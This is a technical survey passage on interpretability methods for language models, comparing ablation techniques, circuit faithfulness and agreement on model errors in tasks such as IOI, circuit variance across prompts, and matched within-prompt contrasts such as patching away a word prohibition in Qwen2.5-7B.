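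A matched counterfactual avoids averaging. The researcher pairs each prompt with a partner that differs only in the feature of interest, then inserts the partner's activation. In the example, present cases receive 0, absent cases receive 10, and every prompt switches. Anything the two prompts share, such as their wording, stays in place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of how consistent circuits are across inputs, describes this option and the average over altered inputs as alternatives. It uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with the average as a check. Li and Janson (2024) write in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that constructing partners takes human judgement for each new task and may be impossible for some. They add that the partner's activation still carries information about the original prompt, so the ablation may remove less than it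 seems to.

How far a given replacement moves a component from one condition towards the other can be calculated. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged statements true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the difference in the verdict. When a researcher sets such a neuron to a value v, the dose is

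dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement itself. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's activation.

If a fraction q of the reference set belongs to the same class as the prompt, mean ablation gives an average dose of 2q − 1. In the example with 20% present cases, this is −0.6 for a present case and +0.6 for an absent one. The ablation moves present cases 80% of the way to the other condition and absent cases only 20% of the way, so it disturbs the rarer group far more. A balanced reference set makes the average dose zero for both groups, but the dose for an individual pair can still be large because it is divided by Δ, which may be small. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude.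 Resampling from a balanced set gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on the class drawn.

This affects how to interpret self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already opposing the ablated neuron, and oppose it less as its signal weakens. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 changed their contribution roughly linearly as the dose went from +1 to −1. Some of the variation in self-repair between prompts could then come from differences in dose rather than in how the model responds. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from only two tasks (these verdicts, and IOI in GPT-2 small), and for the verdicts they used only pairs that the model judged correctly.

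### Mean or resample ablation

The main argument for resampling is that it inserts only values the component takes on its own, never values such as 2 or 6 in the mixture example. McGrath and colleagues call resampling "probably the most principled" of the usual methods. They expect it to preserve properties of real activations that an average may lose, such as the few extremely large values in some language models. Researchers can also control for confounding features by choosing which inputs to draw from.

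The usual reply is that resampling removes information but also inserts information from another prompt, which pushes the model towards that prompt's answer. This is why resampling gave a lower accuracy than mean ablation in the recall of athletes' sports. Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information were missing, the classifier could at best give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If it receives the component's activation from the other input, it gives the wrong label a probability of 100% and the loss is infinite.

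Which objection matters more depends on the research question. Resampling is a concern when measuring how much the model relies on a component, because the measured damage includes the effect of making the model confidently wrong. It is less of a concern when studying what separates cases where the behaviour is present from cases where it is absent, since the researcher wants to push the model towards the other kind of case. But she should then draw replacements from the opposite group. If she draws from the whole mixture, many prompts will receive an activation like their own, and the effects will cancel when averaged.

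The choice of replacement value also affects how components rank. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares ways of finding backup heads on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. It scores each ranking by the probability that a backup head ranks above a non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating them one at a time scored 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with mean ablation. The proposed method, which measures how much a head's effect grows once the main heads are removed, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across the replacements. Here, accounting for interactions between heads helped more than changing the replacement value.

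### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's alternative is to train the replacement value. For a component with a constant value a inserted on every input, optimal ablation chooses

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over inputs x

Here M(x) is the model's normal output on input x, M(x, a) is its output when the component is set to a, and L is a loss that grows as the two outputs diverge. For language models, L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal. Training starts with a equal to the mean activation and adjusts it by gradient descent. Because the target is the model's own output, an ablated model that reproduces a false answer scores as well as one that reproduces a true answer.

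The reason for minimising the loss is that an ablation can do harm in two ways. It can delete information about the input that later layers need, and it can insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Spoofing can make the model treat one input as another, or put it in a state where its components carry contradictory information. Zero, mean and resample ablation all delete everything the component encoded about the input, since the replacement doesn't depend on it. Any loss beyond that of the best constant must therefore come from spoofing. No random replacement can beat the best constant on average, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from the values it might insert.

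Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation, 17.7% of that from resample ablation and 11.1% of that from zero ablation. They attribute most of the damage measured by the older methods to spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to the ranking from matched counterfactuals, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

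In causal tracing, they also tried a trained constant instead of noise to remove the subject of a factual prompt. In GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant and up to 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant thus gave a sharper contrast between layers that matter and layers that don't. As in the original causal tracing experiments, they used prompts that the model completed correctly.

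Optimal ablation does not solve the mixture problem. In the version of the example where the logit difference is the activation minus 5, the probability of the behaviour is 99.3% in present cases and 0.7% in absent ones. With 20% present cases, the best constant is about 3.6, which gives every prompt a probability of 20.4%. This equals the average probability before ablation, so the average effect on the behaviour is again zero, but the behaviour is no longer the most probable answer on any prompt. With 60% present cases, it becomes the most probable answer on every prompt, just as under mean ablation.

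The loss itself does show that the component matters, because a divergence is never negative and so cannot cancel between prompts. In the example with 20% present cases, the average loss is about 0.47, but it is 1.54 in the present cases and 0.20 in the absent ones, even though the component controls both completely. With 60% present cases, the loss is instead lower in the present cases (0.48) than in the absent ones (0.87). The best constant fits the larger group better, so the smaller group has the larger loss. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that the component matters more when the behaviour is rare.

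Li and Janson suggest an extension that fits mixtures better. The researcher trains several constants instead of one and uses whichever works best for each input. In the example, two constants, 0 and 10, reduce the loss to zero. A large loss with one constant and almost none with two would suggest that the component sorts prompts into two kinds. The researcher would still have to check that the two kinds differ in whether the behaviour is present, and not in some other way.

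Li and Janson acknowledge that their method doesn't eliminate spoofing, since some components may have no value that is uninformative to the model. A trained constant might also activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because a model with many spare mechanisms would be wasting capacity. The backup heads in GPT-2 small weaken that argument, at least for the IOI task. The risk is greater when the behaviour is absent, because the researcher is trying to tell an inactive mechanism from a missing one.

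### A disagreement in Gemma-2-2B

An independent researcher found that zero and mean ablation gave contradictory results in Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. The researcher had trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature in layer 12 responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. To find the attention head responsible for this response, the researcher ablated the layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences, each containing a repeated token.

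Zero-ablating head 3 cut the feature's activation by 57%, and the researcher had started drafting an account of head 3 as the feature's source. But mean-ablating the same head over the same sequences raised the activation by 7%, and no head in the layer changed it by more than about 14% under mean ablation. The researcher's explanation is that a head's output is never exactly zero in training, so setting it to zero has unpredictable effects on the model.

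The researcher says the result is limited to one model, one layer and one autoencoder size. The qualitative finding held when they retrained the autoencoder with two other random seeds, but the percentages come from a single run. They did not try resample ablation or natural text. They say the weak effects under mean ablation could mean either that many heads each contribute a little or that backup heads take over. They lean towards the first explanation, with about 60% confidence.

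The mean ablation may not rule out head 3 either. Every sequence contained a repetition, so if the head contributes the same amount whenever a token repeats, its mean preserves that contribution. And if the feature responds roughly linearly to the head, the average change will be close to zero even if the head strongly affects individual sequences, because the changes cancel as the logit differences did in the mixture example. A better test of whether head 3 drives the feature would be to replace the head's output with its mean over similar sequences without a repetition and record the change on each sequence.

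## Circuit experiments scored separately on successes and failures

In the mixture example, measuring effects separately for prompts with and without a behaviour revealed the behaviour's cause. Zhang and colleagues likewise scored circuits separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. They did this for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, a code-completion task, and six model-task combinations from the MIB benchmark.

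### Agreement on correct answers and on errors

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on IOI prompts such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The correct continuation is "Sara", but the model gives "Courtney" the higher logit. They compared only the logits of the two names and took the higher one as the model's answer, so every error was a choice of the repeated name. The model made 884 errors on 100,000 prompts. They ran each circuit on all 884 of those prompts and on 10,000 of the prompts the model got right, with everything outside the circuit ablated.

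Correct agreement is the percentage of the model's correct answers that the circuit also gives. Error agreement is the percentage of the model's errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer. A circuit that answers correctly where the model is wrong has lower error agreement, even though it does the task better than the model.

They tested the manual circuit of Wang and colleagues and three circuits from automated searches. ACDC removes connections one at a time if the output barely changes. EAP-IG estimates the effect of every connection from gradients and keeps the largest. Edge Pruning trains a switch for each connection. All three searches try to match the model's full output distribution, so they give no extra credit for correct answers. With mean ablation, the results were:

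| Circuit | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The manual circuit has a faithfulness close to 1, which is very good by the usual standard, but it picks the correct name on about 85% of the prompts where the model picks the wrong one. These prompts barely affect the faithfulness score because they make up less than 1% of the total. At that error rate, the circuit makes the same choice as the model on about 98.8% of all prompts. A rule that always picked the correct name would match the model on 99.1%, even though it would reproduce none of the model's errors.

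Random damage to the circuits can't explain the result. There are only two names to choose from, so choosing at random would reproduce half of the errors, and all four circuits reproduce fewer than that. The circuits from ACDC and Edge Pruning also have a faithfulness above 1, so they favour the correct name more strongly than the model does. We would expect this if they had left out components that weaken the preference for the correct name.

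Resample ablation raised the manual circuit's agreement with the model to 40.6% on errors but lowered it to 91.2% on correct answers. Some of the gain on errors may come from the circuit making more mistakes. The EAP-IG circuit agreed with the model more often, on 51.4% of errors and 97.8% of correct answers, but it has 6,498 connections, compared with 402 for the ACDC circuit.

### Attempts to recover the errors

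The circuits may reproduce errors poorly because the searches included too few of them. Only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to find the IOI circuits were errors, so a circuit could fail to reproduce them with little effect on its overall score. Zhang and colleagues therefore reran ACDC with errors given half of the total weight. Average agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Searching on 500 errors and 500 correct answers gave similar results, with circuits reproducing 44.2% of errors and 91.4% of correct answers.

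When errors are rare, reweighting loses many more correct answers than it gains errors. On 100,000 prompts with 884 errors, the reweighted circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct answers. Rarity doesn't fully explain why circuits reproduce errors less well than correct answers. Gemma-2-2B gets 38.4% of the search prompts wrong on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from MIB, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its correct choices and only 54.4% of its errors.

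Errors might instead be close calls, in which the model barely prefers the wrong answer and a small discrepancy between circuit and model is enough to reverse the choice. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer for which the gap between the model's two highest logits was within 0.1 of the gap for the error. Close calls explain some of the results on ARC. For a circuit with 2% of the connections of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, correct agreement on ARC-Challenge was 80.0% over all correct answers but 46.7% over the matched ones, lower than the error agreement of 54.9%. The circuit therefore reproduced close calls badly whether the model had got them right or wrong.

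But close calls do not explain the IOI errors. Zhang and colleagues matched 805 of the 884 errors with correct answers, and on these pairs the manual circuit reproduced 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. A gap remained for every combination of circuit and ablation they tried on this task.

The replacement activations could also be responsible, since they come from a reference set that says nothing about why a particular prompt fails. Conditioning the replacements on the model's errors did raise error agreement on IOI, with both mean and resample ablation. However, Zhang and colleagues compared this with a much cruder change, adding a constant to the logit of the repeated name on every prompt. At about the same cost in correct answers, the constant reproduced at least as many errors. (They tuned it on the correct prompts used for the evaluation, which gives it some advantage.)

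This control matters for any study of failures because, when there are only two possible answers, anything that pushes the circuit towards the wrong one will reproduce some errors, starting with the examples where the margin between the answers is smallest. An increase in error agreement is evidence of a mechanism only if it exceeds what a uniform push achieves for the same drop in correct agreement. In a similar correction for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, adding a fitted constant to the logit of each answer letter raised error agreement on ARC-Challenge from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%. But the constants are added after the circuit has finished its computation, so they don't make the circuit a better explanation.

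Optimal ablation did worse than mean ablation on the manual circuit's errors. Error agreement fell to 10.0%, while correct agreement rose to essentially 100%. This is probably because, as in the mixture example, the best constant fits the larger group, which here contains more than 99% of the prompts.

Some circuits reproduce errors as well as successes. In the code-completion task, a four-layer transformer reads a Python function and the start of its docstring (the text that documents the function) and has to name the next argument. Zhang and colleagues scored 14 candidate names, and the model was wrong on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts. With mean ablation, a circuit of 500 connections from EAP-IG reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. With resample ablation, it reproduced 66.3% of each. A random guess would match the model's wrong answer only about one time in 14, so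 this circuit captures much of what produces the errors. However, its answer differs from the model's on about a third of all prompts, and its faithfulness under mean ablation is only 0.651.

A small gap between correct agreement and error agreement can also be a bad sign. For the manual docstring circuit, the gap was 41.3 percentage points with mean ablation and 8.2 with resample ablation. It shrank mainly because correct agreement fell from 77.1% to 47.2%, while error agreement rose only from 35.8% to 38.9%. Both scores are therefore needed, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

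### What the missing heads compute

If the manual IOI circuit lacks the components that produce the errors, adding them should recover the errors. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions, each one attention head at one kind of position, such as the first occurrence of the repeated name or the last token of the prompt. Their search rewarded error agreement and penalised the number of additions and any fall in correct agreement beyond half a percentage point. They used gradients to pick promising additions, then measured the effect of each one directly.

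The final extension has 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts with 225 errors, it raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered correct agreement from 99.3% to 98.9%. The circuit therefore reproduced 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors. A constant push towards the repeated name, tuned to the same correct agreement, reproduced 20.4%. The result also held with resample ablation, where error agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%. On a further 5,200 prompts, correct agreement with mean ablation fell by 0.85 points, which was above the limit used in the search.

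The additions work largely by changing the inputs of heads already in the circuit. Wang and colleagues describe heads called Name Movers, which copy a name to the output, and S-Inhibition heads, which detect which name occurs twice and steer the Name Movers away from it. If we treat the wrong name as the behaviour, the S-Inhibition heads are suppressors.

Zhang and colleagues traced one group of errors to information about the object in the sentence, such as "bone". The added heads carry this information to the S-Inhibition heads and change how those heads read the repeated name. The Name Movers then attend more to the repeated name and copy it. When they patched only the changed output of the S-Inhibition heads into the Name Movers of the original circuit, the circuit made the same error as the model on 120 of the 137 prompts.

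They also replaced what the added heads read at the object's position with what those heads would have read if the object had been "snack". The correct answer returned on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated this with the S-Inhibition heads held at their earlier values, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore acts partly through the S-Inhibition heads and partly through other routes. The experiment doesn't show which property of the word matters.

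A second route starts at the correct name, where five heads in the first layer change how the model represents it. The Name Movers then retrieve the name less strongly, and the Negative Name Movers, which lower the logit of whatever name they attend to, retrieve it more strongly. Patching this change into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while patching the equivalent change at other positions reproduced none. Since 120 and 35 add up to more than 137, at least 18 of the errors can arise through either route.

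These findings suggest why mean ablation hid the errors. Averaging over sentences from the same template removes the influence of a particular object or name, and that influence makes some prompts fail. The ablated circuit therefore receives the input of a typical prompt, and the model answers typical prompts correctly.

The extension still misses 56 of the 225 errors, and the detailed account covers only one circuit for one task. But it shows that the same mechanism can produce both successes and failures. On most of the recovered errors, the heads that normally produce the correct name also produce the wrong one when their inputs are slightly different.

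The search also benefited from treating each head separately at each position, which automated methods usually don't do. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out that a connection can help at one position and hurt at another, leaving its total score close to zero. They ranked the connections of GPT-2 small on the IOI task twice, once letting scores of opposite sign cancel across positions and once adding their absolute values. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, but by only 3.9% when the same ranking was repeated on different subsets of the data. The same cancellation can hide a component when its effects differ in sign between prompts, but here it happens within one prompt.

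Haklay and colleagues also use a measure close to that of Zhang and colleagues, called hard faithfulness, which records whether the circuit's answer is the same token as the model's. Their first demonstration used the task of completing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, and included only prompts that the model answered validly. A circuit can score perfectly on such a set and still give valid answers to all the prompts that the model gets wrong.

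### Whether a task has a single circuit

Dividing prompts into successes and failures assumes that the prompts in each group share a mechanism. Most circuit searches average over all prompts and return one circuit for the task, which assumes that all the prompts share a mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when prompts for the same task rely on different mechanisms.

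The first experiment deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what a given box contains. Each circuit had 5% of the connections of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and was found with EAP-IG. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of prompts from the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, so it matched or beat each specialised circuit on that circuit's own task.

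The circuit combines two mechanisms, which can be seen from its connections but not from the last two scores. Of these connections, 28% occur in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The researcher studying false answers about buildings could have the same problem. If her false answers have two different causes, one search over all of them could return a faithful circuit that describes neither cause.

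Rai and colleagues then looked for mixtures within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but keeping the rule for the correct answer. For 136 pairs of variants across three models, they tested whether each variant's circuit was about as faithful on the other variant as that variant's own circuit. Both circuits passed this test in 43 pairs, only one passed in 86, and neither passed in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but only 0.27 when the question concerned the eighth item.

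The 7 pairs are the best evidence of different mechanisms, because neither circuit accounts for the other variant. The 86 pairs are harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may overlap only partly.

To separate mechanisms without knowing the variants, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before the search. They score every connection on each prompt and keep the connections that carry 99% of that prompt's total score. They then cluster the prompts by which connections remain and search for one circuit per cluster. When they applied the method to mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task.

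Within a task, the method worked well only when the variants differed clearly. For the 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred, 87% to 100% of prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. In 4 of the 7, the circuits from different clusters were clearly faithful to different variants, while random groups showed some such separation in 2. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues set the number of clusters within each task themselves, because the statistical criterion they used elsewhere produced too many. A researcher studying an unexplained behaviour wouldn't know this number.

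They chose tasks on which the models are reasonably accurate, so their results don't show whether failures form separate clusters. But a researcher could use the method to check this by clustering all her prompts without using the outcomes, then seeing whether the false answers are concentrated in some of the clusters. If they are, different mechanisms are a plausible explanation. If they are spread evenly, it becomes more likely that a common mechanism received different inputs, as in the IOI errors.

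### When different circuits do the same thing

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small makes a verb agree with its subject. The prompts came from several sentence templates, which fell into two groups according to their circuits. Circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups. The paper also reports that circuits depend on the template for Pythia-160M and for two other tasks.

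They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because a task can be phrased in endless ways. They also doubt that researchers can reliably control a behaviour by changing its circuit. In one case, they patched a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt into another prompt, and the model favoured singular verbs. Training models with far fewer nonzero weights did not clearly help. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in such models, but in one comparison the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by about the same amount, so the models may have been reusing the same few components for everything.

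Wu and colleagues think extreme scores on single prompts, the other large source of variation, are mostly harmless. Their measurements support the explanation that small denominators cause these scores, since the most extreme ones occurred where the full model's behaviour was close to zero.

The argument about templates depends on whether circuits with different connections carry out different computations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe a case where such circuits carry out the same computation. Their models had to copy a token. Each prompt contained five tokens followed by a target, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first five again, and the correct continuation was the target. There were five conditions. Four each used tokens from a different band of frequency in the training data, and the fifth mixed the bands. Running the search three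 times per condition on each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

Two circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than two from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for frequent ones. These differences suggested that the circuits might be specialised. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those that occurred in only one. Specialised additions would have helped mainly on their own band. In Pythia-1.4b, the additions raised accuracy almost as much on the other bands (73.3 percentage points) as on their own (75.6).

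Most of the differences between circuits came from the search itself. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search in Pythia-1.4b with new prompts from the same band, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits. Yet across all five models, a circuit was about as accurate on another repetition's prompts as on its own. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the accuracy in every model except the smallest, which is poor at the task. The circuits probably differ because the models contain redundant connections. At an OR gate, where any one input is enough, the search keeps only one, and a slight difference in the prompts can determine which.

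They also ran a positive control to check that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and these circuits differed in what they did as well as in their connections. The main result is limited because the circuits treat every position alike, so they could not reveal mechanisms that differ only by position. With mean ablation, specialised connections again showed no significant advantage on their own band, but that comparison is less informative because the common core had stopped working in the larger models.

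Low overlap between circuits is therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms, and Wu and colleagues rely mainly on overlap. But they found a much larger contrast than Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose circuits overlapped by only 1 to 3 percentage points more within a band than between bands. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found a large overlap within each of the two groups of templates and almost none between them. Noise in the search is unlikely to produce such a clear division, so the two groups may well use different mechanisms. Establishing that would require testing circuits from each group on prompts from the other.

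Rai and colleagues did run such tests, and only 7 of their 136 pairs failed in both directions. The one-way failures may only reflect how many connections each variant needs. In the copying task, circuits for rare tokens worked well on frequent tokens, but circuits for frequent tokens worked less well on rare ones. In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy was 92.1% in the first direction and 71.7% in the second. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rare tokens. Rai and colleagues compared circuits with the same share of connections, so a difference in size can't explain the failures they found. But a fixed size could create a similar asymmetry if one variant needs more connections than the other.

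Rai and colleagues and Wu and colleagues changed the form of the prompt, which can change which positions hold the relevant information and the steps needed to reach the answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the form and changed only the tokens. Successes and failures within one IOI template are closer to the second case, since they differ only in names, places and objects. It is therefore better to start by assuming that they share a mechanism and differ in its inputs, and the case study by Zhang and colleagues supports this assumption. Separate mechanisms become more plausible when failures occur mainly with certain phrasings.

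### What faithfulness establishes when the true circuit is known

In all of these experiments except the positive control, the true mechanism is unknown, so researchers had to judge a circuit by how well it matched the model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used ten models from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to contain a specified circuit. Geng, Zhang and their four colleagues all worked on the error study too, so the two papers are not independent.

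Geng and colleagues made altered versions of each true circuit by replacing some of its components with the same number from outside it. They then scored every circuit on faithfulness and agreement. Faithfulness measured how close the circuit's output distribution was to the full model's on 100 prompts. Agreement measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model, including the model's mistakes, on 100 other prompts. They call a pair of circuits misranked if one scores better on faithfulness and the other scores better on agreement.

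Faithfulness calculated with resample ablation misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of the pairs of altered circuits, depending on the model, and the losses in agreement were usually small. Zero ablation was far worse. In one model, it misranked 71.7% of the comparisons between the true circuit and an altered one, and the higher-rated circuit's agreement was on average 61 percentage points lower. The true circuit's agreement was 99.9% in that model, so faithfulness must mostly have rated badly damaged circuits above the true one in these cases. With mean ablation, the same model had no misranked comparisons with the true circuit, but another model had 15.6%.

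Faithfulness can also misrank circuits for ordinary language models. When Geng and colleagues compared altered versions of the manual IOI circuit with the original, faithfulness misranked 33.9% of the pairs with mean ablation and 4.4% with resample ablation. They also compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from the same automated search, on four tasks in pretrained models. With resample ablation, faithfulness misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of these pairs, depending on the search method.

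Geng and colleagues always measured agreement with resample ablation, so these rates favour faithfulness scores that use the same ablation. Some of the extra misranking under mean and zero ablation may only show that circuits behave differently under different replacements, and resampling doesn't necessarily give the right order. Misranking under resample ablation doesn't have this problem, but it could still arise partly from the difference between agreement and faithfulness, since a small change in probabilities can flip an answer while a larger one leaves it unchanged.

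Geng and colleagues think the replacement activations are the main cause. The components inside a circuit still receive inputs from outside it, and ablation changes those inputs. A circuit can then score well because it works with the replacement inputs, even if it is a poor account of what the model normally does. To test this, they took 100 pairs that faithfulness had consistently misranked and restored some of the ablated inputs to their values in the full model, trying up to 50 random selections of inputs for each pair. In 96 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking, both on the prompts used to find it and on new ones.

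Restoring most of the inputs brings any circuit close to the full model, so the smallest restorations are the most informative. In 60 of the pairs, restoring about 5% of the input groups was enough. This result supports the explanation for the selected pairs, but it doesn't show how much misranking in general has this cause. The result also fits the IOI case study, where the original circuit contained most of the heads that produced the errors but lacked the inputs that made them do so.

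A circuit can agree with the model's answers almost perfectly without being the mechanism that produces them. In the InterpBench results, circuits from EAP-IG agreed with the model more often, on average, than the true circuit did in nine of the ten models, and equally often in the tenth. In one model, the true circuit reached 97.3% agreement and the EAP-IG circuits averaged 99.8%. Circuits that score higher than the true one cannot be identical to it. A researcher can therefore use low error agreement to reject a circuit as an explanation of the false answers, but high error agreement is not enough to accept one.

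## Matched contrasts within one model

After sorting prompts by outcome, a researcher can average the activations in each group and look for components where the averages differ. She will nearly always find some, because the groups differ in more than the outcome. For example, if a model names the wrong city mainly for obscure buildings, the averages will differ for components that respond to rare names, long names or foreign words, even if those components don't influence the answer.

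Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured a confounder of this kind. Rana asked Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to complete a sentence with one word but forbade the natural completion, for example by asking for the capital of France and telling the model not to use the word "Paris". The behaviour is using the forbidden word, and its rate depended strongly on the baseline probability, which is how likely the model was to give that word when nothing forbade it. The model used the forbidden word in 5.4% of its responses when the baseline probability was below 0.2 and in 43.9% when it was 0.8 or more.

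By our calculation from the figures for all 2,500 prompts, about 70% of the violations came from prompts in the top range, compared with about 26% of the compliant responses. Comparing the two groups' activations would therefore largely mean comparing prompts that have an obvious completion with prompts that don't. Matching the groups on baseline probability would help, much as Zhang and colleagues matched errors and correct answers on the gap between logits. But researchers can match only on confounders they have thought of and can measure.

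### The difference between two within-prompt effects

A better design makes the same intervention on every prompt and then compares its effects between the outcome groups. For each prompt, the effect is

effect = m(patched) − m(original)

where m is the measure of the behaviour. The contrast between the groups is

contrast = average effect in present cases − average effect in absent cases

Suppose the researcher studying false answers about buildings defines m as the logit of a particular false city minus the logit of the true one. On every prompt, she replaces one component's activation with its value on the same sentence with "this building" in place of the name. The average results are:

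| | False answers | True answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +2.0 | −3.0 | 5.0 |
| Patched | +0.5 | −3.5 | 4.0 |
| Effect | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The component pushes towards the false city in both groups, but by 1 logit more in the group where the answer is false. It therefore accounts for 1 of the 5 logits that separate the groups. Anything the patch leaves unchanged, such as the wording of the rest of the sentence, affects the original and patched runs of a prompt equally, so it does not contribute to the patch's measured effect.

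Each within-prompt effect is causal, because only the component's activation changed. The contrast between the groups is still partly observational, because the researcher did not choose which prompts would get false answers. Suppose the patch has an effect of −2 on every obscure building and 0 on every famous one, whatever the model answers. If obscure buildings make up 75% of the false answers and 25% of the true ones, the average effects are −1.5 and −0.5, as in the table. The component would then help to explain why obscure buildings get more false answers than famous ones, but not why the model is wrong about one obscure building and right about another. To check for this, the researcher has to calculate the contrast separately for obscure and famous buildings.

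Because the two groups start from different levels, she should also measure the effects in logits if she can, to avoid floor effects.

### Taking away a prohibition

Rana used this design on 250 of the prompts, with 50 from each of five ranges of baseline probability. Half were failures, where the model used the forbidden word, and half were successes. The model processed each request with and without the prohibition. Rana then copied the residual stream (the list of numbers that the layers revise in turn) at one layer from the run without the prohibition into the run with it. The effect is the resulting change in the probability of the forbidden word, in percentage points.

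| Patched layer | Effect in failures | Effect in successes |
|---|---|---|
| Any from 0 to 17 | under 1 either way | under 1 either way |
| 18 or 19 | between −1 and 0 | between +1 and +3 |
| 20 to 23 | between −14 and −5 | between +1 and +6 |
| 24 or 25 | between −15 and −14 | between +2 and +7 |
| 26 or 27 | between −14 and −11 | between +24 and +38 |

Patching away the influence of the prohibition makes the forbidden word more likely in successes, as expected, but less likely in failures. In the failures, then, the prohibition on average made the model more likely to say the word. Rana calls this priming, because the instruction has to mention the word to forbid it. An average over all 250 prompts would have hidden the reversal, since it would have been about −5 points at layers 24 and 25.

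The last-layer result is less informative than it looks. Patching there gives the readout the activations of the run without the prohibition, so the effect is the forbidden word's baseline probability minus its probability with the prohibition. Since the prompts are spread evenly over the five ranges, the baseline probability should average about 0.5 in both groups. The measured effects then imply that, with the prohibition, the word had a probability of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 in successes and just over 0.6 in failures. Some difference is inevitable, because the failures are by definition the prompts on which the model used the word.

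In failures, the effect reaches its full size by layers 24 and 25, whereas in successes most of it appears only in the last two layers. If the patch covers only the last token, later layers can still read the prohibition from earlier tokens. The timing would then suggest that the last layers do most of the suppressing, after the mention of the word has had its effect. Testing this hypothesis would require patching individual heads and MLP layers.

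Sampling evenly across the ranges removes much of the confounding by baseline probability, but it makes the patched failures less typical of violations overall. The top range contains about 70% of all violations but only a fifth of the patched prompts. The baseline probability in that range is already at least 0.8, so the prohibition can raise it by at most 0.2. Priming is therefore probably weaker in a typical violation than in the patched failures.

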